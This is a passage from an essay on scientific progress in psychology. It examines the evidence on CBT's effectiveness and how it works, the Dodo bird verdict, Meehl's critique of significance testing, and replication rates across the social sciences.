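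Friborg and Johnsen (2017) defended their original finding in *The Effect of Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy as an Antidepressive Treatment Is Falling*. They replied that the levelling-off in 1995 shows up in the 34 studies that used the clinicians' scale but not in the 67 that used Beck's questionnaire. They also objected that Cristea's team could rule out a decline only in its strictest analysis, which included 29 trials. This second objection is reasonable, since 29 trials could easily miss a modest trend. But the strictest analysis is the one that measures what the treatment adds, so it should count for more than the others.

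In a comment on The Mental Elf's *Battle of the meta-analyses*, one of the reanalysts wrote that nobody disputes that the reported effect of CBT has fallen since the very first trials, one of which was small and reported an effect of about 4. The reanalyst objected to treating the decline as a straight line, which had led some people to wonder when CBT would stop working altogether. Early trials also tend to overestimate benefits in the rest of medicine. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, cite an analysis of 85,000 sets of pooled trials that found this pattern, perhaps because researchers chose promising patients or left disappointing results unpublished.

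Larger analyses have since made a continuing decline look unlikely. *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* (2023) pooled 409 trials with 52,702 patients. It found that CBT had an effect size of 0.79 on depression compared with control groups, and that this had neither risen nor fallen between trials published before 2001 and those published in the two decades after. *Five decades of research on psychological treatments of depression* (2025) covered 562 trials of all kinds of talking therapy, and Xataka On's *50 Years of Research on Depression Therapy Have Revealed a Surprising Truth* quotes the study's researchers as finding "no evidence" that the therapies' effects have improved. CBT's measured effect most likely dropped from inflated early results, then showed no clear trend for a quarter of a century.

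### What an effect size hides

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, an effect size of 0.7 means that the average treated patient ends up better off than about 76% of the control group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. It also means that a randomly chosen treated patient will be better off than a randomly chosen control about 69% of the time.

How large the effect looks depends heavily on the choice of trials and controls. Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 333 trials of talking therapies for depression, more than half of which tested CBT, in several ways:

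| Trials pooled | Effect size | Share of controls that the average treated patient beats |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a waiting list | 0.95 | 83% |
| Compared with usual care | 0.63 | 74% |
| All trials | 0.77 | 78% |
| Only trials with a low risk of bias | 0.62 | 73% |
| All trials, adjusted for unpublished results | 0.43 | 67% |

If 80% of early trials had used waiting lists as controls and only 40% of later ones did, the average effect would have fallen from about 0.89 to 0.76 even if the therapy had stayed the same. Waiting lists have in fact become less common, and trials have become larger and more careful. Simply Psychology's *Five Decades of Research on Psychological Treatments of Depression* gives an effect of 0.67 for all 562 trials but only 0.49 for the high-quality ones.

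This gives defenders of CBT their best argument. If the measured effect has held steady while trials have become stricter, the therapy may have improved enough to roughly offset the effect of the stricter trials. But nobody has isolated that improvement, and on the figures above it would be small.

Unpublished results are harder to allow for. Small trials need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the small trials that get published will show suspiciously large effects. One common correction draws a line through the published trials and reads off the effect that an infinitely large trial would have. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) reports that this correction cuts the effect of talking therapy from 0.72 to 0.18. It objects that small trials may really have larger effects, for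 example because their therapists give more intensive treatment. After setting aside imprecise trials, non-Western samples and some odd results, the same analysis arrives at about 0.5, with most true effects between 0.24 and 0.76. (It also dropped the few trials in which the control group did better, which must have pushed the average up a little.)

Perhaps therapists now see harder cases. This explanation is more plausible if those cases are patients whom other treatments have already failed, for whom *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults* puts the effect at 0.49. It fails if they are patients with more severe depression, because *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?* (2026) found across 387 trials that therapy adds more for people who start out worse.

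Effect sizes are also measured in standard deviations, which can vary between trials. Suppose therapy lowers everyone's score by five points. The effect size is 0.5 in a trial open to all patients, where the standard deviation is 10, but 0.71 in a trial limited to a narrow range of patients, where the standard deviation is 7. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) warn about comparisons of this kind in depression research in *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*.

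Johnsen and Friborg suspected that the placebo effect was fading. According to Mad in America, they thought patients might have less faith in CBT than when it was new, and wondered whether news of their findings would reduce that faith further.

### Therapy for young people

The record for children and teenagers is worse. *Are Psychotherapies for Young People Growing Stronger?* (Weisz, Kuppens and colleagues, 2019) tracked 453 randomised trials of various therapies published between 1963 and 2016. The effects on anxiety rose slightly and those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder fell slightly, but both changes could be due to chance. The effects on depression and on conduct problems, such as aggression, clearly fell. This pattern held with only a few exceptions when the researchers checked whether stricter methods, tougher control groups, more severe cases or shorter treatments could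 explain it.

They compare it with childhood cancer, where fifty years of research raised recovery rates from under 30% to over 80%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a tumour is easier to measure than a teenager's mood, but it shows practical progress large enough to see without statistical analysis.

Some of the fall in the depression figures again comes from correcting early estimates that were too optimistic. Reviews of the first trials for depressed young people found an average effect of 0.99. Weisz, McCarty and Valeri, in *Effects of Psychotherapy for Depression in Children and Adolescents*, applied stricter methods to more trials and found 0.34, and cognitive treatments did no better than others. Weisz, Kuppens and Ng (2017) found 0.29 for depression and 0.61 for anxiety. The benefits seem to last fairly well. Pilling, Fonagy and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term outcomes of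 psychological interventions on children and young people’s mental health*, found an average effect across a range of disorders of 0.39 at the end of treatment and 0.31 a year later.

### Where CBT has done best

CBT's progress is easier to see in the range of problems it treats than in its effect on any one of them. Beck designed it for depression. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025) pooled 375 trials covering 11 disorders. It found effect sizes above 1 for specific phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder, between 0.5 and 1 for depression, bulimia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and several kinds of anxiety, and only 0.31 for bipolar disorder. Some of the larger effects are inflated by comparisons with patients on waiting lists, which are more common in research on anxiety and trauma.

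Panic disorder is probably the best case, though its effect size is not the largest. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.83 for psychological treatments in general. Panic disorder stands out because a theory came first. In the 1980s many psychiatrists thought panic attacks were a chemical malfunction, because they could trigger attacks in patients by infusing sodium lactate or having them breathe extra carbon dioxide. The British psychologist David Clark proposed in 1986 that people panic because they mistake a harmless sensation, such as a racing heart, for a sign that they are about to die or go mad. The thought frightens them, the fear makes their heart race faster, and the cycle repeats. If Clark was right, changing what people believed about the carbon dioxide should change whether they panicked.

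William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow tested this in 1989. They had 20 patients breathe air with 5.5% carbon dioxide and told them that whenever a light came on, they could reduce the flow by turning a dial. The light came on for only half of them, and the dial did nothing. Eight of the ten patients who never saw the light panicked, compared with two of the ten who did see it. The sample is tiny, but a purely chemical theory gave no reason to expect the result, so this is a new fact of the kind Lakatos wanted.

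Clark then developed a treatment in which patients deliberately bring on the sensations they fear and learn that nothing terrible happens. In a 1994 trial with 64 patients, it did better after three months than relaxation training or imipramine. Patients who still misread their bodily sensations at the end of treatment were more likely to do badly later.

The 2023 analysis also found that CBT and drugs worked equally well for depression at first, but that CBT was ahead by 0.34 six to twelve months later. There were few trials, and the difference didn't hold up in every check. Still, it is what one would expect if patients learn something they can keep using after the sessions stop.

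Clark and the economist Richard Layard persuaded the British government to pay for psychological therapy on a large scale, and in 2008 England began a national service that now sees more than a million people a year. About half of those who finish a course fall below the cut-off scores for both depression and anxiety, up from well under half in the early years. Some of them would have recovered anyway, and there is no control group to show how many. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy for adult mental disorders* (2025) also reports good results from routine care at 29 German university clinics.

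The internet has made CBT cheaper and more widely available. Programs that people work through without a therapist still have an effect size of 0.45 for depression, according to the 2023 analysis. For teenagers and young adults, *Internet and Computer-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety and Depression* found an effect size of 0.52 for depressive symptoms compared with little or no treatment. Delivering half the benefit to ten times as many people is practical progress even if the treatment itself is no better. CBT has a stronger claim to this kind of progress than psychoanalysis, which nobody has delivered on a similar scale.

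### More treatment, no less depression

Depression has not become less common, although it should have if effective treatment has spread so widely. In England's national mental health survey, the share of people with common mental disorders (mostly depression and anxiety) who were getting treatment rose from 24% in 2007 to 39% in 2014 and 48% in 2023–24. Much of that treatment was medication. Over the same years, the share of working-age adults with such a disorder rose from 17.6% to 18.9% and then to 22.6%. Surveys in Australia, Canada and the United States up to 2015 also found more treatment and no drop in the number of people who needed it.

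Even a large increase in therapy might lower the share of adults with depression only slightly, which would explain part of the puzzle. The Mental Elf reports that symptoms at least halve in 41% of depressed patients who get therapy and about 17% of those in control groups. So for every 100 people treated, about 24 benefit who otherwise would not have. Suppose 10% of adults are depressed, and the share of them getting therapy doubles from 25% to 50%. Out of every 100 depressed people, 25 more get therapy and 6 more improve. Even if all 6 recovered, the share of adults with depression would fall only from 10% to 9.4%. A survey of 7,500 people could easily miss a change that small, because the difference between two such surveys varies by about half a percentage point by chance.

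A small benefit from treatment can be hard to see in population figures, but that doesn't explain why reported depression has risen. One explanation is that more people are becoming depressed, because of loneliness, debt, smartphones or something else, and that the rise would have been larger without treatment. Another is that people now recognise and admit to feelings they used to keep quiet about. Both are plausible but a little too convenient, because either could be used to defend any treatment, even one that doesn't work.

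In 2022 the Dutch psychologist Johan Ormel and colleagues, including Steven Hollon, who worked with Beck, examined the possible explanations in *More Treatment but No Less Depression*. They doubted that a rise in new cases had cancelled out the benefit of treatment. They put more weight on the limits of the treatments, which they thought work less well than published trials suggest, even less well in ordinary clinics, and least well for people whose depression keeps coming back. Those people make up a large share of the people depressed at any given time, so a treatment that mainly speeds up recovery for everyone else won't reduce the total much.

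If doctors adopt the treatments that trials show to work, patients in the trials' usual-care groups should do better with each decade. Mad in America describes a study by Cuijpers and colleagues that tested this and found no clear improvement over time. This suggests a problem with delivery, in that the treatment exists but ordinary care has not improved.

Prevention might do more to reduce the total number of people with depression. *Long-Term Effect of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Managing Subclinical Depression* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials with people who had some symptoms of depression but not enough for a diagnosis. CBT cut their risk of developing major depression by 38%, though the evidence relied on participants' self-reports.

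### Taking the treatment apart

In 1996 Neil Jacobson, a psychologist at the University of Washington, tested Beck's claim that CBT works by correcting distorted thinking. He and his colleagues left pieces out of the treatment and assigned 150 depressed outpatients to three versions of it:

- *Behavioural activation*, in which therapists only helped patients to plan and do more of the things that might give them pleasure or a sense of achievement.
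- Activation plus work on automatic thoughts.
- Full cognitive therapy, which also went after the deep beliefs that supposedly produce the automatic thoughts, such as "I am unlovable".

All three groups did about equally well, both at the end of treatment and six months later, although on Beck's theory the third should have done best. The therapists were experienced in cognitive therapy and expected the full version to work best, so lack of enthusiasm doesn't explain the result. Even patients who had only been encouraged to do more things changed their negative thinking just as much as those whose therapists had worked on it directly.

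Later trials mostly had similar results. Sona Dimidjian and colleagues reported in 2006 that behavioral activation worked better than cognitive therapy for more severely depressed patients. In a 2016 trial of 440 adults in England by David Richards and colleagues, junior mental health workers with brief training in activation got the same results as qualified psychotherapists giving CBT, for less money. *Cognitive restructuring, behavioral activation and cognitive behavioral therapy* (Ciharova, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials of work on thoughts alone, activation alone and the two combined, and found that none was clearly more effective than the others.

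Defenders of the cognitive theory can fairly say that most of these trials are too small. With 50 patients in each group, as in Jacobson's trial, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.56 standard deviations. That is about as large as the whole effect of therapy compared with usual care. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, they would need almost 400 patients in each group. So the trials rule out the idea that changing thoughts produces nearly all of therapy's benefit, but not that it produces some of it.

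Internet treatment makes larger tests practical because a program can switch each component on or off. Edward Watkins and colleagues did this in 2023 with 767 adults and seven components. People improved whichever combination they got. Only training in becoming absorbed in what one is doing clearly added to the benefit, and it added little. Challenging negative thoughts did not stand out. In 2021, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared the components used in 76 earlier trials of internet CBT. Behavioral activation seemed to help, and relaxation seemed, if anything, to do harm.

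This is progress in understanding by Dellsén's measure, though it is rather disappointing. Researchers know better than they did in 1980 which parts of CBT a depressed patient can probably do without, but they don't know which part the patient needs.

### Whether thoughts change first

The other way to test Beck's explanation is to check the order in which thoughts and mood change. If therapy relieves depression by changing thoughts, then thoughts are a *mediator* of its effect. Therapy should therefore change thoughts more than a control treatment does, and thoughts should change before mood does. Patients whose thoughts change most early on should also improve most afterwards, even among patients whose mood has improved equally so far. The comparison has to account for earlier improvement in mood because gloomy thoughts are themselves a symptom of depression. Someone who cheers up for any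 reason will stop thinking "nobody likes me", so a researcher who measures thoughts and mood only at the end will find that both changed but cannot tell which changed the other.

Beck's account does fairly well on some tests. In 1990 Robert DeRubeis and colleagues found that changes in thinking during the first half of cognitive therapy predicted how much patients' depression lifted in the second half. Such changes did not predict improvement among patients on drugs alone. In 1999 Tony Tang and DeRubeis noticed that many patients in cognitive therapy improve abruptly between sessions. They listened to recordings of the sessions just before these improvements and heard patients revising their beliefs more than in other sessions.

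But researchers later found the same sudden improvements in therapies that do not target thoughts, and even in patients taking a placebo. Cristea and colleagues pooled 26 trials in 2015 and found that CBT reduced distorted thinking by about half a standard deviation compared with control groups, but not clearly more than other talking therapies or drugs.

The timing of improvement also raises doubts about whether CBT works by changing beliefs. *Dose-response relationship in cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* found that symptoms lift fastest early in CBT, with a similar pattern in other therapies. Therapists usually spend the first few sessions explaining the treatment and planning activities, and get to the harder work on beliefs later. Work that starts in the sixth session can hardly explain why a patient is much better by the fourth, although hearing that bleak thoughts may be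 mistaken could change them quickly.

Most studies measured thoughts and mood only a few times, often weeks apart, which is too seldom to show which changed first. Some researchers want to manipulate the supposed mediator directly, as Sanderson's team did with the dial. *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (Southward and Sauer-Zavala, 2021) argues for this approach. Other researchers have shifted their focus from what people think to how they think. *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* (Stenzel, Keller and colleagues, 2025) treats rumination and worry as one process that many disorders share and through which therapy may work. This change to the theory is reasonable, but it still needs the same evidence about timing.

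### The argument from equal outcomes

In 1936, Saul Rosenzweig noticed that therapists of every school could point to cures, and that each took those cures as evidence for their own school's theory. He thought the theories couldn't all be right, and quoted the Dodo in *Alice in Wonderland*, who declares after a chaotic race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Psychologists still call the claim that all therapies work equally well the "Dodo bird verdict".

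Rosenzweig had no trials to draw on, but later researchers ran them. The 2023 analysis found that CBT beat other therapies for depression by only 0.06, and the difference disappeared in most of its checks. Psychodynamic therapy, which developed from Freud's treatment, does about as well as CBT. In a Dutch trial published in 2013, Ellen Driessen and colleagues gave 341 depressed patients 16 sessions of either psychodynamic therapy or CBT. Between a fifth and a quarter of each group recovered. In 2017 Christiane Steinert and colleagues pooled 23 trials that compared psychodynamic therapy with established treatments, mostly CBT, for various disorders. The psychodynamic patients did worse by about 0.15, which was within the margin the researchers had set beforehand for treating the therapies as equivalent.

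A successful treatment supports the theory behind it only if success would have been less likely were the theory false. Suppose someone gives Beck's theory a 20% chance of being true and thinks a therapy based on a true theory will succeed 90% of the time. If therapies based on false theories succeed only 20% of the time, a successful trial should raise that person's confidence to 53%. If they succeed 80% of the time, it should rise only to 22%. The 80% figure is much closer to the truth, because therapies based on different theories all succeed and at least some of those theories must be wrong. Freud's inference that his theory was true because it cured patients fails for the same reason, as would Beck's if he had relied only on cures.

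Horgan takes equal outcomes as a sign that the science of mind has made no progress, but they don't show that. They don't count against Beck's theory either, because a true theory could easily lead to a treatment no better than its rivals. They just mean that the theory lacks the support people often assume it has.

One reply is that some treatments work better than others for particular disorders. Stig Poulsen and Susanne Lunn, Danish researchers who had developed a psychoanalytic treatment for bulimia, compared it with CBT in a trial with 70 patients. After five months, 42% of the CBT patients had stopped bingeing and purging, compared with 6% of the psychoanalytic patients. After two years, the figures were 44% and 15%, although the psychoanalytic patients had had weekly sessions throughout and the CBT patients had finished long before. Poulsen and Lunn published the result in 2014 even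 though it went against their own treatment, so it is hard to attribute to bias. Phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder also seem to need treatments in which patients face what they fear. The Dodo's verdict fits depression best, and researchers have run more trials on depression than on any other problem.

Different therapies may also produce the same result through different mechanisms, as surgery and drugs may for a bad back. Or they may share a mechanism without their therapists knowing it. An analyst who helps a patient see that she is treating her boss as if he were her father is, among other things, correcting a mistaken belief. Some cognitive theorists hold that every successful treatment for depression, including drugs, ultimately works by changing how people think. That could be true, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, since the success of a rival treatment then counts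 as evidence for it. Popper made a similar objection to Adler's psychology, which he thought could explain any case.

Rosenzweig's own explanation was that all therapies share the important things: someone who listens, a reason to hope and a story that makes sense of the trouble. Supporters of this view often cite the bond between patient and therapist, because patients who rate it highly tend to do better, with a correlation of about 0.28 across some 300 studies. But patients who are getting better also tend to like their therapists more, so this explanation has the same problem with timing as Beck's.

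### Which patient needs which therapy

Equal averages could hide large differences between patients. If half of all depressed patients did well only in CBT and the other half only in some rival therapy, the two therapies would appear equally effective in a trial. Anyone who could tell the two kinds of patient apart beforehand could double the success rate by giving each patient the right therapy. That ability would also be good evidence that somebody understood how the therapies work.

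In 2014 DeRubeis and colleagues proposed a way to predict which treatment would help a given patient more. Using data from a trial of cognitive therapy and an antidepressant, they predicted each patient's final score under both treatments from facts recorded at the start, such as marital status, employment and recent stressful events. A clinician could then choose the treatment with the better predicted score. Patients who had happened to get the treatment that the method favoured did better than those who hadn't. But the researchers chose the predictors using the same trial they tested them on, so the method may be less accurate for new patients.

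In 2021, Suzanne van Bronswijk and colleagues ran the out-of-sample test with two Dutch trials that compared CBT with *interpersonal therapy*, which works on patients' relationships. In the first trial, patients who got the therapy its formula favoured had an advantage of 0.57 standard deviations. When the researchers applied each trial's formula to the other trial's patients, the advantage shrank to 0.16 in one direction and 0.27 in the other, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

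Prediction has worked better for deciding how much treatment a patient should start with. Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues used an algorithm to help decide which patients in the English service should skip the usual first step of guided self-help and go straight to a full course of therapy. In their trial of 951 patients, published in 2022, 52% of those whom clinicians assigned with the algorithm's help improved reliably and recovered, against 45% of those assigned in the usual way. That is a real gain, tested on new patients. But the algorithm mostly picks out people who are likely to do badly with little help, which is easier than predicting that someone will do well in one therapy and badly in another.

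*Efficacy and moderators of cognitive behavioural therapy versus interpersonal psychotherapy* (Lin, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to pool individual patients' records from trials of the two therapies and look again for signs of who does better in which. Pooling is needed because most trials are too small even to detect a difference between two therapies. Detecting a difference of the same size between how much two halves of the patients gain from a therapy takes about four times as many people.

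## Whether findings in psychology hold up and accumulate

Much of psychology outside therapy is research on memory, perception, personality and social life. For that research to progress, its findings have to hold up when someone repeats the study. Larry Hedges, a statistician then at the University of Chicago, pointed out in 1987 that nobody had directly compared physics and psychology on this, although most people assume that physicists do far better.

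### Consistency in physics and psychology

Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, noticed that the two fields already used the same statistic to check whether repeated measurements agree. Physicists call it the Birge ratio. It compares each result's distance from the average with its *standard error*, the typical size of the error that chance alone would cause:

Birge ratio = sum of ((result − average) ÷ standard error)² ÷ (number of results − 1)

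Suppose three laboratories measure something and get 10, 12 and 14, each with a standard error of 2. The results are one, zero and one standard errors from their average of 12, so the ratio is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1, the value expected if the results differ only by chance. A larger ratio means more disagreement.

Hedges compared 13 sets of measurements from physics with 13 sets of studies from psychology and education. The physics sets covered the masses and lifetimes of particles such as the muon, and each included at least ten experiments. The other sets covered subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability, school desegregation and the effect of teachers' expectations on pupils' IQ. The ratio of the observed variation between results to the variation expected by chance averaged 2.11 in physics and 2.09 in psychology. In each field, the results in 6 of the 13 sets disagreed by more than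 chance could easily explain. The physicists' own published averages had a lower ratio, 1.43, but left out a third of the experiments. Hedges reduced the psychology ratio to 1.32 by leaving out only 4% of the studies.

The comparison makes psychology look a little better than it should. Hedges chose the psychology reviews partly because they used rigorous methods. In six of them, the calculation also allowed for differences that the reviewers expected, such as larger sex differences after puberty, while the physics calculations made no such allowance.

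More seriously, the ratio measures disagreement only relative to the errors that researchers report. If the three laboratories had reported a standard error of 1 instead of 2, the same results would have given a ratio of 4. By 1980 the best measurements of the muon's lifetime had errors below 0.01%. A psychology experiment with 40 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations, as large as many of the effects that psychologists study. The two fields can therefore have the same ratio even when physicists disagree only about the fifth digit of a value and psychologists disagree about whether an effect exists.

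Hedges replies that physical measurements can be bad in absolute terms too. In 1967 and again in 1969, one laboratory measured how well the same sample of gadolinium conducts heat. It claimed an accuracy of 1% the first time and 0.5% the second, but the results differed by up to 500%. This example is a good corrective to an idealised picture of physics, but I doubt many physicists would call it typical.

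Hedges's figures mostly show that psychologists report the size of their errors about as accurately as physicists do. They do not show that psychologists understand their subject as well as physicists understand theirs, and Hedges says the figures do not measure whether theories build on one another.

The psychologist George Howard proposed comparing how accurately each field's theories predict, and thought psychological theories that combine several influences on behaviour had recently improved. His comparison is closer to what the critics have in mind, but it needs a common scale. An error of 5 points on an IQ of 100 is 5%, but it would be 0.5% if psychologists added 900 to everyone's score. The skill score avoids this problem because it divides one error by another.

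### A slope from physics to the social sciences

In the nineteenth century, Auguste Comte ranked the sciences from astronomy to sociology by the complexity of their subjects. Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, tested this ranking on 2,434 papers that each tested a hypothesis. If researchers in "softer" fields have more freedom to interpret their data, they should more often report support for their hypotheses. In space science, 70.2% of papers reported support, compared with 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry, the highest share of any discipline.

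Success rates don't rise evenly across the sciences, though. After an adjustment for papers with several hypotheses, the odds of success in physics were 2.4 times those in space science, and the odds in the general social sciences were only slightly higher, at 2.7 times. In psychology and economics they were about five times as high as in space science. A high success rate could also mean that psychologists test safer hypotheses, or that they are usually right.

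Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, looked for signs of agreement in nearly 29,000 papers. For example, researchers who agree on the basics should need fewer pages to justify a study and should cite newer work. On most such measures biology fell between the physical and social sciences, so the difference looks gradual. But agreement is only indirect evidence of progress, since, as Kuhn noted, even theologians make progress in the eyes of those who share their premises.

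### Meehl's paradox

Lakatos borrowed from Paul Meehl the idea that better data make tests harder to pass in physics and easier in psychology. In the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a statistician admits to having missed this point on an earlier reading, although Meehl italicized it in the paper's first paragraph.

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, contrasts theories that predict a number with theories that predict only a direction. In the eclipse test, Einstein's theory predicted a shift of 1.75 seconds of arc for a star at the sun's edge, and older physics predicted about 0.87. A measurement that could be off by a whole second of arc would fit either prediction, but a more precise one would rule out at least one of them.

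When a psychological theory predicts only the direction of a difference between groups, researchers check whether the difference is *statistically significant*. This usually means that chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same. But groups nearly always differ a little for reasons unrelated to the theory, so with a large enough sample, a worthless theory passes this test about half the time.

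*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) calls these background differences the "crud factor". In the 1960s Meehl and David Lykken compared 15 facts from a survey of 57,000 Minnesota school leavers, such as birth order, religion and hobbies, two at a time. All 105 pairs were significantly related. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. On a widely used personality questionnaire, men and women answered 507 of 550 items differently, including "My hands and feet are usually warm enough."

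Meehl then works out how often a worthless theory would pass. Suppose any two traits typically correlate at 0.30, and a researcher splits a group into top and bottom halves on one trait and compares them on the other. The halves will differ by about 0.48 standard deviations. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl thinks is typical, the difference will be significant 64% of the time. The theory predicts the right direction half the time, so it passes in about 32% of studies, not the 5% people tend to assume. With 100 people in each half, it would pass in about 48%.

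Other faults make good theories look bad. A study with too few people might miss a real effect 40% of the time. Meehl compares this to a chemist testing for acid with litmus papers from a jar in which 40% are the wrong kind. Since the faults bias results both for and against theories, by unknown amounts, Meehl concludes that we can learn almost nothing about a theory by counting its successes and failures.

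This later version of the argument covers studies that compare people without randomly assigning them to treatments. It does not cover randomized experiments, because random assignment spreads existing differences, such as religious denomination, evenly across the groups. The argument therefore does not apply to Sanderson's experiment with the dummy dial or to most therapy trials. But the paradox limits what Hedges's comparison can show, because the Minnesota correlations would surely replicate in another 57,000 students and still not support any particular theory.

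### The replication record

Many published findings in psychology do not hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments in which people seemed to sense future events, and other teams failed to replicate them. Around the same time Diederik Stapel, another social psychologist, admitted inventing data. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* traces much of the reform that followed to these events.

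In 2015 Brian Nosek and some 270 colleagues published the results of repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The replication rate was about 50% in cognitive psychology, which covers subjects such as memory and attention, and 25% in social psychology.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger project that retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 49% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the original direction, which counted as a success. For about 10%, it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

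| Field | Papers retested | Replicated | Median correlation in originals | Median correlation in replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Chance could easily account for the differences between fields, so the table gives no reason to think economists' findings are more reliable than psychologists'. Results were more favorable to economics in an earlier project, in which Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory economics experiments in 2016 and 11 replicated.

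A replication can fail even when the effect is real. The typical replication in the 2026 project had 545 participants, enough to detect an effect of the size first reported almost every time, but it would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) combined each original result with its replication, corrected for bias in the original, and found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method. The estimated effects were much closer in size to those in the replications than to those in the originals. Evidence of some effect is only mildly reassuring, though, if Meehl is right that some effect is nearly always present.

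Replication rates vary more within psychology than between psychology and neighbouring fields. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* tested 35 hypotheses. In the United States, where researchers had done most of the original studies, 56% of the results replicated, compared with 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. In an earlier project on the psychology of scarcity, only 22% replicated. The rate was much higher in personality research, where Christopher Soto retested 78 reported links between personality traits and outcomes such as divorce or success at work in 2019, and 87% replicated.

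In 2018 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 findings, each in about 60 samples around the world, to test whether replications fail because they use the wrong sort of people or place, as defenders of failed findings often say. About half the findings replicated, and those that failed overall mostly failed everywhere.

Even repeating a study's calculations can be hard. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on independent teams' reanalyses of 64 recent articles from a leading journal. The teams fully reproduced the results 58% of the time when they started from the original researchers' cleaned data, but only 28% of the time when they started from the raw data.

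Similar figures for physics and chemistry are scarce. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found 49 papers on large efforts of this kind, of which 67% were in the social sciences and 12% in the physical sciences. The journal *Organic Syntheses* offers a rough comparison, because a member of its editorial board has every recipe repeated before publication. In recent decades it has rejected roughly a tenth of submissions because the repeat failed, though chemists who submit there know that someone will check their work. In 2017 Jongwoo Park, Joshua Howe and David Sholl examined published measurements of how much carbon dioxide certain porous crystals absorb, which nobody had checked before publication, and judged about a fifth of them to be outliers. Findings in chemistry probably hold up better than those in psychology, but not perfectly.

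### Results that have lasted

Some psychological findings are both numerical and old. In the 1830s Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can feel between two weights is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 204 to notice a difference from 200. Similar rules hold for brightness and loudness, with different fractions. Weber's work led to *psychophysics*, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Because the rule predicts a number, researchers could use better measurements to find where it goes wrong, which is how Meehl said testing works in physics. They found that it fails for very faint stimuli, and that for pure tones the fraction shrinks slightly as the sound gets louder.

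In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when relearning them. He saved 58% after twenty minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. In 2015 Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the experiment, with one person spending 70 hours on the lists, and got a very similar forgetting curve. Psychologists still argue about the curve's exact formula, partly because the average of many people's curves can have a different shape from the individual ones.

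Choices about risk are nearly as regular. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of choice, anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked about 4,000 people in 19 countries the original questions, and 94% of the results replicated, though the effects were often weaker.

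### Mastroianni and Alexander

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks his field has little to show for its work. In Experimental History's *Is psychology going to Cincinnati?*, he proposes five tests of whether psychology is making progress. He finds that it passes only one, which is overturning common sense. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people recover from misfortune faster than they expect and do not understand how a bicycle works.

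Another test is whether psychologists can beat people who know no psychology. Mastroianni cites a comparison of the "Big Five", the standard scientific model of personality, with a Myers-Briggs-style test and the Enneagram, both developed outside academic psychology. The Big Five was best at predicting facts such as whether someone was married or had a criminal conviction, but its lead shrank or vanished when the rival tests used full scores instead of sorting people into types. The result is embarrassing for academic psychology, though less than it seems, because the four Myers-Briggs scales measure roughly the same things as four of the Big Five traits.

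Mastroianni also asks whether psychologists can put their knowledge to use. Besides the lack of improvement in therapy, he cites a study that tried 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym more often and found that fewer than half worked. He can think of only a few technologies that psychology has produced, such as an app for memorising things. This is too harsh, since engineers design colour screens using experiments from the 1920s in which 17 people matched coloured lights. Psychophysicists also found that listeners cannot hear some sounds behind louder ones, and MP3 files are small because they leave those sounds out.

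His last test is whether old questions now seem silly, as a question about the four humours would to a doctor. He says they do not, since 29% of practising therapists trained in the tradition descended from Freud. But that figure covers only therapists, and few researchers who study memory or vision use the concept of the id.

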